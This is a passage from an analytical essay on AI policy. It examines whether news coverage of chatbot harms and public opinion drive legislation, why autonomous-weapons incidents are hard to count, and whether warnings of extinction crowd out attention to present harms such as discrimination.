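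Press reports also do not establish that a chatbot caused the harm. Chung and colleagues (2026), in JMIR Mental Health, studied news reports of mental health crises linked to chatbots and concluded that it would take systematic research and formal safety monitoring to tell whether the reported harms match real clinical patterns. Their sample was 71 articles about 36 cases, according to the team's summary in Stuff (2026).

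Reported incidents surged in 2025 and state chatbot bills surged in 2026, which fits the theory that news coverage leads legislators to act. But yearly totals are too coarse to settle the question, since New York passed its companion-chatbot law in spring 2025, before much of that year's coverage appeared. The lawsuits could also have driven both increases.

Chatbots were also prominent in the news for other reasons. The media-measurement company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that ChatGPT featured in 36% of AI coverage (*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, 2026). Many of those stories must have been about products and money, but they meant that a legislator proposing a chatbot bill did not need to explain what a chatbot was.

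Algorithmic discrimination produces fewer incidents of this kind. The AI Incident Database (2026) added entries numbered 1471 to 1618 between May and July 2026, and placed only five of them under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, a theme that includes the scoring of job applicants. Rejected applicants seldom know enough to contact a reporter.

### Why autonomous weapons are hard to count

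None of these figures isolates autonomous weapons. Allaham and colleagues searched for "autonomous weapon" and "weapons system", but any stories about misuse of the weapons went into the same domain as scams and disinformation. We can therefore tell almost nothing from that domain's 33% share about how much coverage the weapons received. Weapons probably account for little of it. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts reported incidents by the same list, and most of those it attributes to malicious actors in the last three years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks.

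A better search would not fully solve the problem, because the OECD monitor relies on reputable news outlets to detect incidents, and armies rarely tell reporters whether software chose a target. Much of the news about autonomous weapons also concerns talks, policies and contracts rather than incidents. The count could therefore be low even if there were plenty of coverage and plenty of harm.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is more informative than a total, because news coverage of it drew Congress's attention within days but does not appear to have led to any law restricting the weapons at issue.

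### Tweets, newspapers and Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested the order of events statistically by comparing three sets of texts from 2017 to 2019: about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Schiff used keyword lists to identify whether each text dealt with innovation and the economy, ethics, or competition between countries.

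Schiff first looked at week-by-week changes in pairs of these series. The table shows how much more than usual Congress tweeted in a week when public messages or Times articles were one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation measures how much a series typically varies.

| Subject | More public messages | More Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | +22% | +13% |
| Innovation and the economy | +20% | +18% |
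| Ethics | +13% (not significant) | +14% (not significant) |
| International competition | +4% (not significant) | +4% (not significant) |

In the other direction, when Congress tweeted more, the public's messages rose by only 2% and the newspaper's coverage by 8.5%. Schiff put all three series into one model in which each could affect the others over the following two weeks. Public attention to AI still predicted congressional attention and accounted for 9–10% of its variation, while Congress had no such effect on the public. The newspaper's effect was borderline.

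The result for ethics is not conclusive. Only 413 congressional messages dealt with ethics in three years, so a real effect would be hard to detect. A link as strong as the one Schiff found would turn up by chance about one time in seven. Over this period, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Members may have learned about biased software from journalists, academics and advocacy groups, who were publicising it in those years.

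Prediction also does not establish causation, as Schiff acknowledges. The models leave out elections and focusing events. If a company unveils a striking new system on Monday, thousands of people may post about it that day and a senator may post on Thursday without having read any of their posts. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual segment of the public. Many probably work in technology, which would help explain why they wrote so much about innovation. Tweeting also takes much less commitment from legislators than holding a hearing or introducing a bill.

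An analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 combined news coverage of AI and Google searches for it with a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. Regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month to one a month after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, when coverage was most enthusiastic. The volume of news did not help predict regulatory events once the analysis accounted for searches. Searches predicted more positive coverage, but positive coverage did not predict searches. The tests could not show whether public attention led to regulation or whether new products increased coverage, searches and regulation at the same time.

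### What the public worries about

Surveys suggest that people worry about extinction when asked about it, but worry more about harms that affect them more directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Respondents could agree without having to say which other priority should give way.

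*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern. Companion chatbots touch on the last two. However, a message that raises concern in a survey may not lead anyone to call a legislator.

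Public opposition has not been enough to restrict autonomous weapons. In an Ipsos survey published in 2021, 61% of adults in 28 countries opposed their use. Campaigners against the weapons commissioned the survey, and opinion may have shifted since the weapons came into wide use in Ukraine. Even an accurate figure would matter little in Geneva, where one government can block a treaty that most people want. Testing whether public opinion explains why regulators treat chatbots and weapons differently would require asking the same people about both, and how much each would affect their vote.

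### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics say the extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

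The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which is some support for the critics, though the drop was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

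This is good evidence against a simple kind of distraction, in which a reader who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. But it comes from a single reading of a few headlines, and years of such stories might have a different effect. It also concerns individuals, who can worry about two things at once. Committees have limited time, so a hearing on one risk may well take time from another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention an open question.

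State legislation offers little support for the critics' argument. California and New York passed laws on both companion chatbots and frontier models in 2025, so work on one did not prevent work on the other. Discrimination bills also failed in states that had no frontier law. If another issue crowded out those bills in 2026, it was more likely chatbots than extinction, because far more legislators were working on chatbots. But discrimination bills were already failing in 2025, before the surge in chatbot bills, so the overlap in timing does not show that one caused the other. A proper test would compare committees that took up frontier models or chatbots with similar committees that did not, to see whether the first group began holding fewer hearings on discrimination.
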